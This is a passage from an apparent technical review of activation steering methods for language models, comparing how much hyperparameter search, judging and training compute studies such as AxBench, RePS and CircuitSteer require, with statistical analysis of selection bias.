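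The abstract reports correlations of *r* = 0.44 between granularity and the number of trials needed to reach 95%, and *r* = −0.46 between granularity and the best utility found. The body of the paper gives rank correlations of 0.37 for trials and −0.46 for utility. Even with the higher figures, granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in either measure. Users can use it to identify a difficult concept before they run any trials, but they can't use it to determine how many trials to plan for.

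### Failures of steering or failures of search

Robertson and colleagues argue that many reported failures of steering come from too narrow a search. They think a useful vector often exists, but researchers miss it because they test only one layer or too few strengths.

Their results are good evidence that using a fixed layer can be misleading. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer ranged from 5 to 45 depending on the concept, and the best strength from 1.0 to 4.5. A comparison of steering with prompting on Gemma 3 27B also supports this. After extensive search, the best steering configuration outscored the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts, and fell short by more than two points for only two, "evil" and the Golden Gate Bridge. This comparison favors steering, because the researchers picked the best of many steering configurations but averaged the prompts. Steering beat the best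 of the five prompts for only 3 of the 20 concepts.

Granular concepts tended to end up with lower utility than other concepts, which suggests that they don't just need more trials to reach the same level. On Llama, the best configurations for "evil" and "self-deprecating" reached only 59.9 and 62.6 after extended search, not far above what a fluent answer without the concept would get. Robertson and colleagues also tried other ways of building the vectors for eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Giving more weight to the more consistent prompts changed utility by 0.1 points on average, and removing the least consistent prompt lowered it by 0.7. They conclude that the variation between questions limits what any single vector can do.

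The most direct test would be to rerun failures reported in earlier papers with a larger search, but the study doesn't do this. Its evidence fits a weaker claim, that an untuned layer or strength makes steering look worse than it is. Hundia and colleagues' results for survival instinct on Qwen suggest that some apparent failures also come from taking the hidden states at the wrong tokens, a setting that a search over layers and strengths doesn't cover.

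### The best of 110 noisy scores

A larger search takes more compute. It also tends to inflate the winning score on the validation questions, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

Suppose that all 110 configurations have a true accuracy of 80%. On 50 questions, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

The highest of 110 independent, normally distributed scores lies about 2.54 standard errors above their true mean. The winner's measured accuracy would therefore be about 0.14 too high, at 94% instead of 80%. (An exact calculation, which accounts for the 100% limit on accuracy over 50 questions, gives 0.13.) The table shows how the inflation depends on the size of the search and of the validation set.

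| Configurations tried | Inflation with 50 questions | Inflation with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 110 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Narrowing the search with *d*′ therefore reduces both the inflation and the compute. Adding validation questions also reduces the inflation, but makes every trial take more compute.

Real sweeps should have less inflation than this, because their scores aren't independent. All the configurations are tested on the same 50 questions, and neighbouring layers and strengths often give the same answers. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score, which doesn't affect which configuration scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.07. Differences in quality also reduce the inflation, because many configurations in a sweep are too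 poor to get the top score by luck.

A separate test set removes the bias, because the chosen setting's luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to new ones. The test score still has a standard error of about 0.057 with 50 questions, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Hundia and colleagues say that they followed this procedure. Yet across 60 combinations of model, behaviour and source of hidden states, a wider search never has a lower test score than a narrower one. The scores differ in more than 60 comparisons, sometimes by only 0.01 or 0.02. This is surprising, because validation scores are noisy and a wider search should occasionally choose a setting that does worse on new questions. Test scores may have influenced some of the choices, though the paper says they did not. If so, the full sweep's scores would be the most inflated, and *d*′ would have recovered more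 of the true gain than the paper reports.

Robertson and colleagues used the same 100 questions to guide the search and to report the best utility. This inflates the results of two 50-trial searches by similar amounts, so it matters little when they are compared with each other. The comparison with prompting is more sensitive to it, because five of steering's ten wins over the average prompt were by less than 2.5 points. The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When two other models rescored the answers from a 39-configuration sweep on Gemma 3 27B, they and the original judge all agreed on the best configuration for only 9 of the 20 concepts. The utilities the judges gave to their different choices were still closely related, so many of the top configurations were probably near-ties.

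### How small a sweep can be

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, acknowledge that every new model needs its own sweep but argue that the cost stays modest. They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion after a system prompt had told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. They give three reasons:

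- Steering works best in the middle layers, so users don't need to test the earliest and latest ones.
- The same ranges of strengths worked for all the behaviours they tested.
- The differences between layers are large compared with the noise, so a small test set is enough.

Their own sweep was much larger than this advice implies. On Llama, they tested three steering methods at 80 layers, with 5 to 7 strengths per method, using 112 prompts for honesty and 40 for compassion. The simplest method, which adds a fixed vector, required 80 × 5 × 112 = 44,800 answers for honesty alone. If they ran every combination, the three methods required 231,040 answers across both behaviours, and a version that steered only the generated tokens required as many again.

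Robertson and colleagues used the same Llama model, so their results can be used to check the first reason. The best layer was between 24 and 45 for 19 of their 20 concepts. Limiting the sweep to those 22 layers, with five strengths and 40 prompts, would take 4,400 answers, about a tenth of the 44,800. Herbster and colleagues found their best layers between 26 and 32, but that range would have missed the best layer for more than half of Robertson and colleagues' 20 concepts.

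The third reason holds for finding a region that works but not for choosing the best configuration within it. With the fixed vector, honesty rose from 24 under the malicious prompt to 75 at the best configuration, with a margin of 2.9 points on 112 prompts. With 40 prompts, the margin would be about 4.9 points, which is small enough to tell a good layer from a useless one but often too large to separate two good neighbours. This matters little if neighbouring configurations perform almost equally well, which depends on the method. Herbster and colleagues found that small changes in layer or strength sharply reduced the fixed vector's performance. Their two other methods, which edit only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary, worked over a wider range.

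Herbster and colleagues chose configurations using the same prompts that produced their main scores, so those scores may be somewhat inflated. Their tests on other benchmarks are better evidence that the chosen settings work. For example, one of their selective methods raised Llama's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used a far smaller search in a study of 36 writing styles. They first tested layers 16 and 20 at strengths from 1 to 5, with five questions per configuration, and kept the configuration that expressed the style most strongly among those scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then varied its strength by up to 0.5 in either direction, in steps of 0.1. They stopped early if a configuration scored at least 90 for style while remaining coherent.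 With five questions per configuration in both stages, the search needs at most about 100 answers per style.

The table compares the work needed to build the vectors with the work needed to choose a configuration, for one behaviour on one model.

| Study | To build the vectors | Configurations × questions | To choose a configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues, multiple choice | 600 passes | 110 × 50 | 5,500 passes |
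| Hundia and colleagues, free text | 256 answers | 110 × 32 | 3,520 answers |
| Robertson and colleagues | 1,000 answers | 50 × 100 | 5,000 answers |
| Herbster and colleagues, fixed vector for honesty | 100 answers | 400 × 112 | 44,800 answers |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 5,000 answers before filtering | about 20 × 5 | about 100 answers |

Subbiah and colleagues spent about fifty times as much on generating training answers as on the search. Their study shows that a sweep can be very small, but a small sweep can leave the cause of a failure unclear. After tuning, some styles remained barely visible or made the text incoherent. Rhyming, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective styles on both models. These styles may be hard to express with a single vector, or they may have needed a layer other than 16 or 20. Ranking configurations on five questions is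 also noisy, so the search could have rejected a better one by chance. The researchers say they lacked the time and resources to tune every setting exhaustively.

A user may also need to repeat the search for each new use. When Subbiah and colleagues applied vectors tuned on short general questions to summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, while tweet style became stronger. When they combined two vectors, the average expression of each style fell by at least 15 points with every method they tried, and they suggest that the strength may need retuning whenever the number of styles changes. Tuning 36 styles on two models for a single task takes 72 searches. That requires 7,200 answers at 100 per search, or more than 250,000 at the 3,520 per search of the full free-text sweep.

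## AxBench: choosing a strength for every concept

The contrastive studies each searched for a good layer and strength for at most 36 behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on about 2,000 concepts. At that scale, the researchers fixed the layers in advance for most steering methods but still chose a strength for every concept.

### The benchmark

AxBench takes its concepts from the feature labels of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. AxBench uses GemmaScope, an openly released set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and takes 500 labels from each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B). Typical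 concepts are rental services and their equipment, layout attributes in a user interface, and biographical information about a person.

Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The other 72 are ordinary responses from the model to be steered. Concepts share these ordinary responses, so 500 concepts have 36,216 training examples in total instead of 72,000.

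To test a method, the researchers ask it to bring the concept into answers to instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2: for expressing the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that scores 2 each for relevance and fluency but never mentions the concept gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

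The table shows the main results. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, trains one vector to detect a concept in a text and to steer towards it. The methods in the two autoencoder rows add a single feature's direction to the hidden states. The researchers identified the feature by its label for the first row, and picked the one that best separated their training examples for the second.

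| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
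| Autoencoder, feature by label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, feature by training data | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Full fine-tuning covers only the first 20 concepts on the smaller model. LoRA and LoReFT edit four layers at once, so for them the layer in the heading indicates only which set of concepts was used. The three methods missing from the table averaged between 0.098 and 0.127.

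In AxBench, prompting scores about the same as LoReFT on the smaller model and much higher on the larger one. Prompting and difference in means both have zero trainable parameters, but difference in means scores only about a quarter as much. The autoencoders score poorly even though the concepts come from their own feature labels, which should have given them an advantage.

### Seventy judged answers to choose one number

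Wu, Arora and colleagues drew ten instructions for every concept and generated an answer to each instruction at each of 14 strengths. They chose the strength with the highest overall score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

That makes 140 answers and 420 judge scores per concept. One method on one set of 500 concepts takes 70,000 answers and 210,000 scores, and all four sets take 280,000 answers and 840,000 scores. Eight of the twelve methods need a strength, so the whole comparison takes about 2.2 million answers and 6.7 million scores. Half of these are for testing, so a user who only wants to choose a strength needs 70 answers and 210 scores per concept.

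Prompting doesn't require choosing a strength. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini receives a short request to write a prompt that makes another model mention the concept. The prompt can include worked examples, and the user puts it before every instruction. LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning don't require choosing a strength either, because AxBench runs them at their trained strength.

| Method | Training examples per concept | Answers to choose a strength | Judge scores |
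|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none, but one prompt from GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA, LoReFT, full fine-tuning | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in means, ReFT-r1 | 144, half of them shared | 70 | 210 |
| Autoencoder, feature by label | none, but a trained and labelled autoencoder | 70 | 210 |

Setting the strength also requires data. AxBench multiplies one of the 14 values by the vector's largest activation on a separate set of about 76 examples per concept. These examples exist mainly for a second test, on detecting concepts in text. For the autoencoders, the researchers looked up the largest activation on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes the labels.

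Wu, Arora and colleagues put the cost of training data at about $0.008 per concept. They paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. If a judge call takes 370 input tokens and 90 output tokens, a guess based on the length of their templates, the 210 calls per concept that judge the strengths would cost about $0.023, roughly three times as much as the data. For 500 concepts, data and judging together would cost about $16, while writing 500 prompts would cost about five cents. The ratio is large, but the difference is unlikely to decide anyone's choice of method, at least with a judge this cheap.

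The steered model also uses a modest amount of compute. On Gemma-2-9B, computing a difference-in-means vector at layer 20 requires running 72 new examples of 118 tokens each through about half the model. Choosing the strength requires generating 70 answers of up to 128 tokens with the whole model, which takes about twice as much compute.

With only five instructions for choosing among 14 strengths, a lucky result can lead to a poor choice, and the steering method then scores lower than it could. Prompting avoids this loss, but it also got no search. Robertson and colleagues found a clear difference between the average of five prompts and the best one, so a search over prompts would probably have raised its score too. A larger search for every method might narrow or widen the gap between prompting and steering.

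Besides search, the methods also differ in their reliance on training data. AxBench draws its training instructions by subject, so the examples for a mathematical concept come from GSM8K, while the test instructions come from AlpacaEval. A trained method therefore has to apply what it learned from maths problems to general questions, whereas a prompt contains nothing learned from those problems. The researchers raised this explanation in their follow-up, after finding that scores differed widely between text, code and maths concepts.

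### Trained vectors, tuned as detectors

The trained steering vector comes last in the table, with an average of 0.026. The researchers trained it to make the 72 positive responses more likely. The result looks odd because Sinii and colleagues got large gains on maths from vectors of the same form.

The way AxBench chose training settings probably explains much of it. Wu, Arora and colleagues tuned each trained method on a set of ten concepts. The listed settings allow 48 configurations for the trained vector on the smaller model, 40 each for LoRA and LoReFT, and 192 for ReFT-r1. But for every method that can detect concepts as well as steer, they kept the configuration that detected best, citing limited compute. Detection needs neither generated answers nor a judge, so each trial takes much less compute.

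The drawback of this saving is that the trained vector hardly steers, although it detects concepts well, averaging 0.912 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Similarly, picking the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept slightly lowered the average steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A proxy for the judge is useful only if it ranks configurations roughly as the judge would, and here it apparently did not. Hundia and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to replace their judge with a check on hidden states.

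### RePS: preference pairs and sampled strengths

The follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tuned on steering scores and gave each method a fixed budget. It introduced a training objective called reference-free preference steering (RePS), which uses 72 training pairs per concept. Each pair has one instruction *x*, a response *y*ᶜ that contains the concept and a plain response *y*.

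Ordinary training only raises the probability of *y*ᶜ. RePS first compares the two responses while the steering vector is active:

Δ⁺ = (β/|*y*ᶜ|) log *p*(*y*ᶜ | *x*) − (1/|*y*|) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here |*y*| is the length of a response in tokens, and dividing by it stops longer responses from dominating. The weight β is the log-probability of *y* minus that of *y*ᶜ in the unsteered model, but never less than 1. It gives more weight to steered responses that the model would normally find unlikely. A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two responses. For this term, the method removes from the hidden states whatever part points along the vector, and the plain response should win. Training minimises

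−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The finished vector has as many values as one from ordinary training, but it takes more compute to produce. Each pair requires the probabilities of two responses under two interventions, so an epoch takes about four forward and backward passes per pair, compared with one in ordinary training. The search also led to more epochs for RePS vectors, 18 instead of 6 on Gemma-2-2B and 18 instead of 12 on Gemma-2-9B. If the two kinds of response are about equally long, the RePS vector took roughly twelve times as much training compute as the ordinary one on the smaller model and six times as much on the larger. The extra plain responses also add to the data, though they take no more to produce than the steered ones.

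The paper also changes how the strength is set during training. Earlier methods trained a vector at one fixed strength and varied the strength only afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues draw a strength at random during training, from ten values between 2 and 20 for vectors on Gemma 2, and apply the same idea to ordinary training. Scores varied much more between tuning runs without this sampling, so a user who samples is less likely to need a long search for training settings that work. The researchers still had to choose a strength after training, and they tested 14, from 2 to 50, on every concept.

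### Equal budgets

For each pairing of objective and method, Wu, Yu and colleagues allowed 72 tuning runs on the two Gemma 2 models and 168 on Gemma-3-12B and 27B. They combined two batch sizes, two learning rates, three numbers of epochs and two dropout values into 24 settings, and tried each setting at three layers on Gemma 2 and seven on Gemma 3.

Searching with a full set of 500 concepts would have taken far too long, so every run used only three. To choose them, the researchers trained RePS vectors for ten random concepts and kept the three whose scores most closely followed the average. Choosing concepts with RePS vectors may have biased the development set slightly towards RePS.

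| Method | Training objective | Gemma 2, average of four sets | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector | ordinary | 0.650 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | ordinary | 0.640 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | ordinary | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
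| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The scores for Gemma 3 cover 100 concepts, with improved training data and answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. The researchers chose the 768-token limit because prompting scored best with it on average, so the choice did not put the prompting baseline at a disadvantage.

With ordinary training, the plain steering vector's score rose from 0.026 in AxBench to 0.650, moving it from last place among the trained methods to slightly above LoRA. On the Gemma 3 models, it beat LoRA by about a quarter of a point. The new objective added another 0.07 on Gemma 2 and 0.04 or less on Gemma 3, so most of the improvement came from changes unrelated to preference pairs.

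The follow-up sampled strengths, judged tuning runs by steering scores and used higher learning rates all at once, so it isn't possible to tell which change mattered most. For the trained vector, AxBench had tried rates up to 0.02 and chosen 0.01, while the follow-up tried only 0.04 and 0.08. Any of the three changes could explain the vector's improvement, but they are all changes to the training recipe and the hyperparameter search, which don't affect the parameter count.

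Prompting still scores highest on models of 9B and larger. On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat it on both sets of concepts (0.793 to 0.798 for LoRA and 0.758 to 0.805 for LoReFT, against 0.698 and 0.731 for prompting). The RePS vector beats it on one set. On Gemma-3-27B, the best trained method scores 0.28 below prompting. Tuning therefore corrected the ranking of the trained methods, but AxBench's main result still holds for larger models.

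RePS also beats BiPO, an older preference objective, by a wide margin. BiPO vectors average 0.192 on Gemma 2, and the researchers dropped the method for the larger models. RePS and BiPO had equal numbers of runs but different training recipes, because BiPO trained at a single strength while the other two objectives sampled ten.

### What an equal number of runs leaves unequal

A fixed number of runs is fair only if the grid contains good settings for every method. On Gemma 2, all methods shared the learning rates 0.04 and 0.08. These may suit a vector, but AxBench had tuned LoRA between 0.0003 and 0.005, and Lee and colleagues found LoRA extremely sensitive to the learning rate. The follow-up scales LoRA's edits differently, so its rates aren't directly comparable with AxBench's. Still, for LoRA and LoReFT on Gemma 3, the researchers switched to a second grid with rates between 0.001 and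 0.01, and they say they did so to get good performance. Nobody reports how LoRA on Gemma 2 would have done with lower rates.

The published grid also gives LoRA and LoReFT only 24 distinct configurations, not 72. The layer search applies to steering vectors, while LoRA and LoReFT edit a fixed set of four layers. Their rank and edited positions were fixed too, although *ReFT* found that LoReFT gains from careful choices of both. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might show LoRA and LoReFT at their best.

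The researchers say in an appendix that they excluded LoReFT on Gemma-3-27B because getting a reasonable result would have taken an impractically large number of tuning runs. The results table nevertheless lists scores of 0.129 and 0.436 for it. These are better read as what LoReFT achieves without adequate tuning than as what it can do on that model. They still count against it in practice, since a user would need to do the same tuning.

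Noise limits what any of these budgets could achieve. When the researchers repeated a tuning run with a new seed, the best steering score changed by up to 0.05. The final comparison between ordinary training and RePS on Gemma-3-12B used only one seed, and the scores differ by just 0.011 for vectors and 0.007 for LoRA, too little to tell which method is better.

A search of this size adds less training per concept when more concepts share the settings it finds. On Gemma 2, 72 runs on three concepts train 216 vectors, which adds about a fifth to the 1,000 vectors that the final test needs for each model. On Gemma 3, 168 runs train 504 vectors, five times the 100 needed for the final test. At the reported five to eight minutes per concept, those 504 vectors take between 42 and 67 hours to train for one method and objective. Someone who wants a single behaviour and has no published settings to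 copy would have to run the whole search for one vector.

Judging adds to this. If every tuning run scored the usual 140 answers per concept, the 72 runs needed about 30,000 answers and 91,000 judge scores. These scores are used to choose the training settings, and choosing a strength for each new concept still takes another 70 answers.

### Training an autoencoder before steering with it

An autoencoder must be trained before its features can be used as steering vectors. After that, a feature appears to take less work than any other vector, because it needs only an index in the autoencoder's dictionary, with no examples of the concept and no further training.

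An autoencoder has an encoder matrix, which detects features, and a decoder matrix, which holds their directions. For a model of width *d* and a dictionary of *z* features, each matrix has *dz* entries. GemmaScope's dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features at a width of 3,584, or about 940 million parameters. The steering vector is one row of the decoder and has 3,584 values, but someone had already trained about 262,000 times as many parameters to produce the dictionary.

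AxBench doesn't report how much compute was used to train GemmaScope, but the earlier FLOP estimates allow a rough calculation. Training the autoencoder's 940 million parameters takes about 5.6 billion FLOPs per token, at 6 FLOPs per parameter. Running the frozen model up to layer 20 to produce the hidden states takes another 8.6 billion. A billion tokens of training text would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. ReFT-r1 trains on 144 examples of about 118 tokens for three epochs, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per concept at this layer. Each billion tokens of autoencoder training therefore uses as much compute as training ReFT-r1 vectors for about 10,000 concepts.

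The compute used to train the autoencoder is not unreasonable when spread over all 131,072 features. Even with ten billion tokens of training text, it would take less compute per feature than ReFT-r1 takes per concept. The autoencoder also finds features nobody specified, whereas ReFT-r1 users have to name each concept first. Spreading the compute over all features makes little sense if users want only a few behaviours, or if most features steer badly. Saving the hidden states and reusing them for several dictionaries reduces the compute needed for each, and sharing one public release among many research groups spreads it further.

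The dictionary's features also have to be labeled before steering, because the dictionary is of little use until somebody knows what they mean. Language models wrote most of the labels in AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues suspect that these labels contributed to the poor scores, because they tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

### Better labels, at the price of another search

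Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this suspicion with human labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, that the posters had tagged by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

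On several forums, the selected features steer Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, far above the original autoencoder scores but still below prompting. These results are more modest than the claim in the paper's full title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

Even the match with LoRA comes from scores measured under different conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their tags, and they worked at layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, which suggests the tags are easier concepts. The selection of concepts also favours the autoencoder. AxBench scores every concept on a fixed list, while the new pipeline keeps the 50 concepts for which it found the best features. A user who needs one particular behaviour can't choose a concept by how good its feature is.

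Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a larger search for strengths. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 answers and 1,200 judge scores, compared with AxBench's 140 and 420. Fifty pairs take 20,000 answers for one forum at one layer. AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen misread it as using one strength for all features and present their separate choice for each feature as an improvement.

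Their control suggests that the bigger search was not the main cause of the gain. With 100 random features and the original labels, they got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. Features from their pipeline steered better than random ones even with the original labels, so the choice of feature seems to matter as well as the wording. These results are good evidence that AxBench understated what the best features can do, but weaker evidence that a dictionary will contain a good feature for any concept a user brings.

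To produce the better labels, the pipeline needs a tagged dataset and a pass through the model to collect activations. The researchers also adjusted its settings by hand over several rounds on seven of the forums. They report that most forums take up to 24 hours on a single H100 node. That time excludes training the autoencoders, which they downloaded.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses several autoencoders at once. It links features at neighbouring autoencoder layers that are active on the same texts and point in similar directions. It keeps the links that are more common in texts showing the target behaviour, averages the features at each layer into one vector, and adds all the vectors together with a single strength. Finding the features is a one-time step that takes only forward passes and some algebra.

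The paper calls the method training-free but acknowledges that it requires the autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, it uses four autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, and roughly 300 million parameters in total, to produce four vectors with 9,216 values in total. Timing only the discovery step would leave out most of the compute needed to produce those vectors.

Across eight combinations of model and dataset, CircuitSteer was the only method that reduced the unwanted behaviour every time without making the text much less predictable. But ITI, which needs only small classifiers on the attention heads, achieved a larger reduction on four of the eight, including 0.356 against CircuitSteer's 0.156 for sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B. If a model already has public autoencoders, a user can try both methods with little extra compute. Otherwise, training the autoencoders that CircuitSteer needs would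 take far more compute than anything else in the comparison.

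## Prompt-only steering vectors: paying for tuning once

After training a RePS vector, the user still has to choose its strength, from 14 candidates in AxBench. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues propose training the strength together with the direction, which removes this step, and restricting the edit to a few tokens of the prompt. The first change adds one trainable parameter (3,585 instead of 3,584 on Gemma-2-9B), and the second adds none. But joint training needs a larger search before it produces its first useful vector, so the compute per vector depends on how many vectors share that search.

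### Training the strength with the direction

Steering adds α*v* to a hidden state, so only the product of the strength α and the direction *v* affects the model. How the product is split still matters during training, because Adam moves every number by roughly its learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. On Gemma-2-2B, the best full-sequence vectors (those that act on the prompt and the answer) started with α at about 96. With a learning rate of 0.04 for *v*, one step then moves each entry of α*v* by about 3.8, compared with 0.04 if α were fixed at 1. This probably helps explain why AxBench's trained vectors, which used a fixed α of 1, barely steered.

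To find suitable learning rates, Bao and colleagues analyse how training behaves as the model's width *d* grows. One step changes the product by

Δ(α*v*) = (Δα)*v* + α(Δ*v*) + (Δα)(Δ*v*)

They require the edit and each of these three terms to stay about the same size at any width. A term that grew with the width would make training unstable, and one that shrank would mean that the strength or the direction hardly learned. Under Adam, Δα is about as large as the strength's learning rate η_α, and each entry of Δ*v* is about as large as the direction's learning rate η_v. The last term is therefore about η_α × η_v, which gives the main result:

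η_α × η_v = constant

If one learning rate rises with the width, the other has to fall in proportion. The remaining two terms limit the starting values, which must not grow faster with the width than their own learning rates. In practice, the researchers scale η_v as 1/√*d* and η_α as √*d*, and they start the strength at β√*d*, where the user has to choose β.

The analysis gives the rates of growth but not the constants, so it doesn't replace a search. It implies that η_α should rise by about 25% from Gemma-2-2B (width 2,304) to Gemma-2-9B (width 3,584). In the search for prompt-only vectors with the ordinary training objective, the best η_α fell from 10 to 0.1. Some of that may be noise, since prompt-only vectors worked with a fairly wide range of rates at some starting strengths. Still, nobody could have predicted the best value for the 9B model from the one for the 2B model. The more useful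 practical finding is that, in trials on ten concepts, vectors expressed the concept best when β was above 1 and the strength was learned faster than the direction.

### 768 extra runs and 55 vectors

Bao and colleagues calculate when the extra search pays for itself. Joint training has five settings to tune: the number of epochs, two learning rates and two starting sizes. They count four for the older method, which samples strengths during training and selects one afterwards. With four candidate values per setting, the difference is

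4⁵ − 4⁴ = 1,024 − 256 = 768 runs

The older method then needs 14 more runs for every vector, one per candidate strength. The two methods therefore take the same total number of runs at about 55 vectors (768/14).

| Vectors | Sampled strengths: 256 runs, plus 14 per vector | Joint training: 1,024 runs once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 1,024 |
| 55 | 1,026 | 1,024 |
| 500 | 7,256 | 1,024 |

For a single vector, joint training takes almost four times as many runs. For 500, it takes about 2 runs per vector, compared with 14.5. (Both totals leave out the final training of each vector.)

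The 768 is an upper limit, because some settings had fewer than four candidates. The researchers' grid for the Gemma 2 models has 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 configurations for each type of vector and objective. Even if the older method needed no initial search, the savings would offset these 192 runs after 14 vectors. But the researchers judged configurations on three development concepts, so if they ran the full grid on all three, they trained 576 vectors to choose one configuration. The listed grid may not be exact, since it omits 0.01, one of the learning rates they selected.

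### Tuning runs and selection runs

The calculation treats all runs as equal, but a tuning run takes more work than a selection run. In a selection run, the user generates answers with a finished vector at one strength and has a judge score them. In a tuning run, the user has to train the vector before doing the same.

Training a vector at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B for 12 epochs on 72 examples of about 119 tokens takes roughly 860 trillion FLOPs. (In *HyperSteer* (2025), training one ReFT-r1 vector took a similar amount, about 666 trillion.) Each selection run generates ten answers of 128 tokens, which takes about 7.5 trillion FLOPs, less than a hundredth of the 860 trillion. All 14 selection runs add about 12% to the compute for training the vector, not counting the judge.

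The difference in time is smaller because generating text one token at a time uses a processor inefficiently. Bao and colleagues report that training a vector on Gemma-2-2B takes about 1.5 minutes with the ordinary objective and up to 8 minutes with a preference objective. They don't report how long a selection run takes. If it takes ten seconds, which is a guess, a tuning run takes 10 to 49 times as long.

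The equal count also leaves out some of the older method's tuning work. Training doesn't determine a vector's best strength, so tuning requires scoring each trial vector at several strengths. The last column below accounts for this. It compares 576 tuning runs for joint training with the published RePS grid, which has 24 configurations per layer. On three concepts, that makes 72 vectors, each scored at 14 strengths.

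| Cost of a tuning run, in selection runs | Break-even with 768 extra runs | Break-even with the published grids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 vectors | at once |
| 5 | 274 | 113 |
| 10 | 549 | 293 |
| 50 | 2,743 | 1,733 |
| 100 | 5,486 | 3,533 |

For AxBench's 500 concepts, joint training therefore saves effort only if a tuning run takes less effort than about 9 selection runs by the first calculation, or 16 by the second. With the guess of ten seconds, the ordinary objective meets only the second threshold and the preference objective meets neither. The figure of 55 is much too low for someone who counts FLOPs, but it may be about right for someone who has spare processors and mainly wants to avoid judge calls.

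After the initial search, joint training also lets a user train a vector for a new concept and apply it immediately, without test instructions or a judge. The break-even point doesn't measure this benefit.

### New concepts, layers and models

The search is worth sharing only if its settings work for other concepts. The three development concepts, which Wu, Yu and colleagues had also used for RePS, were online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal cases. They partly overlap with the 500 test concepts, but three concepts can hardly affect an average over 500.

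The settings worked for most concepts, but the ten on which prompt-only vectors scored worst on Gemma-2-2B were all about code (eight) or maths (two), and all scored 0.1 or less. Code and maths make up about a third of the test concepts and none of the development concepts, so a more varied development set might have led to better settings for them. The low scores could also come from the mismatch between AxBench's training and test instructions for these subjects.

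Retuning was less necessary when the amount of training data changed. With 3 examples per concept instead of 72, the existing settings scored 0.438 and retuned settings scored 0.433.

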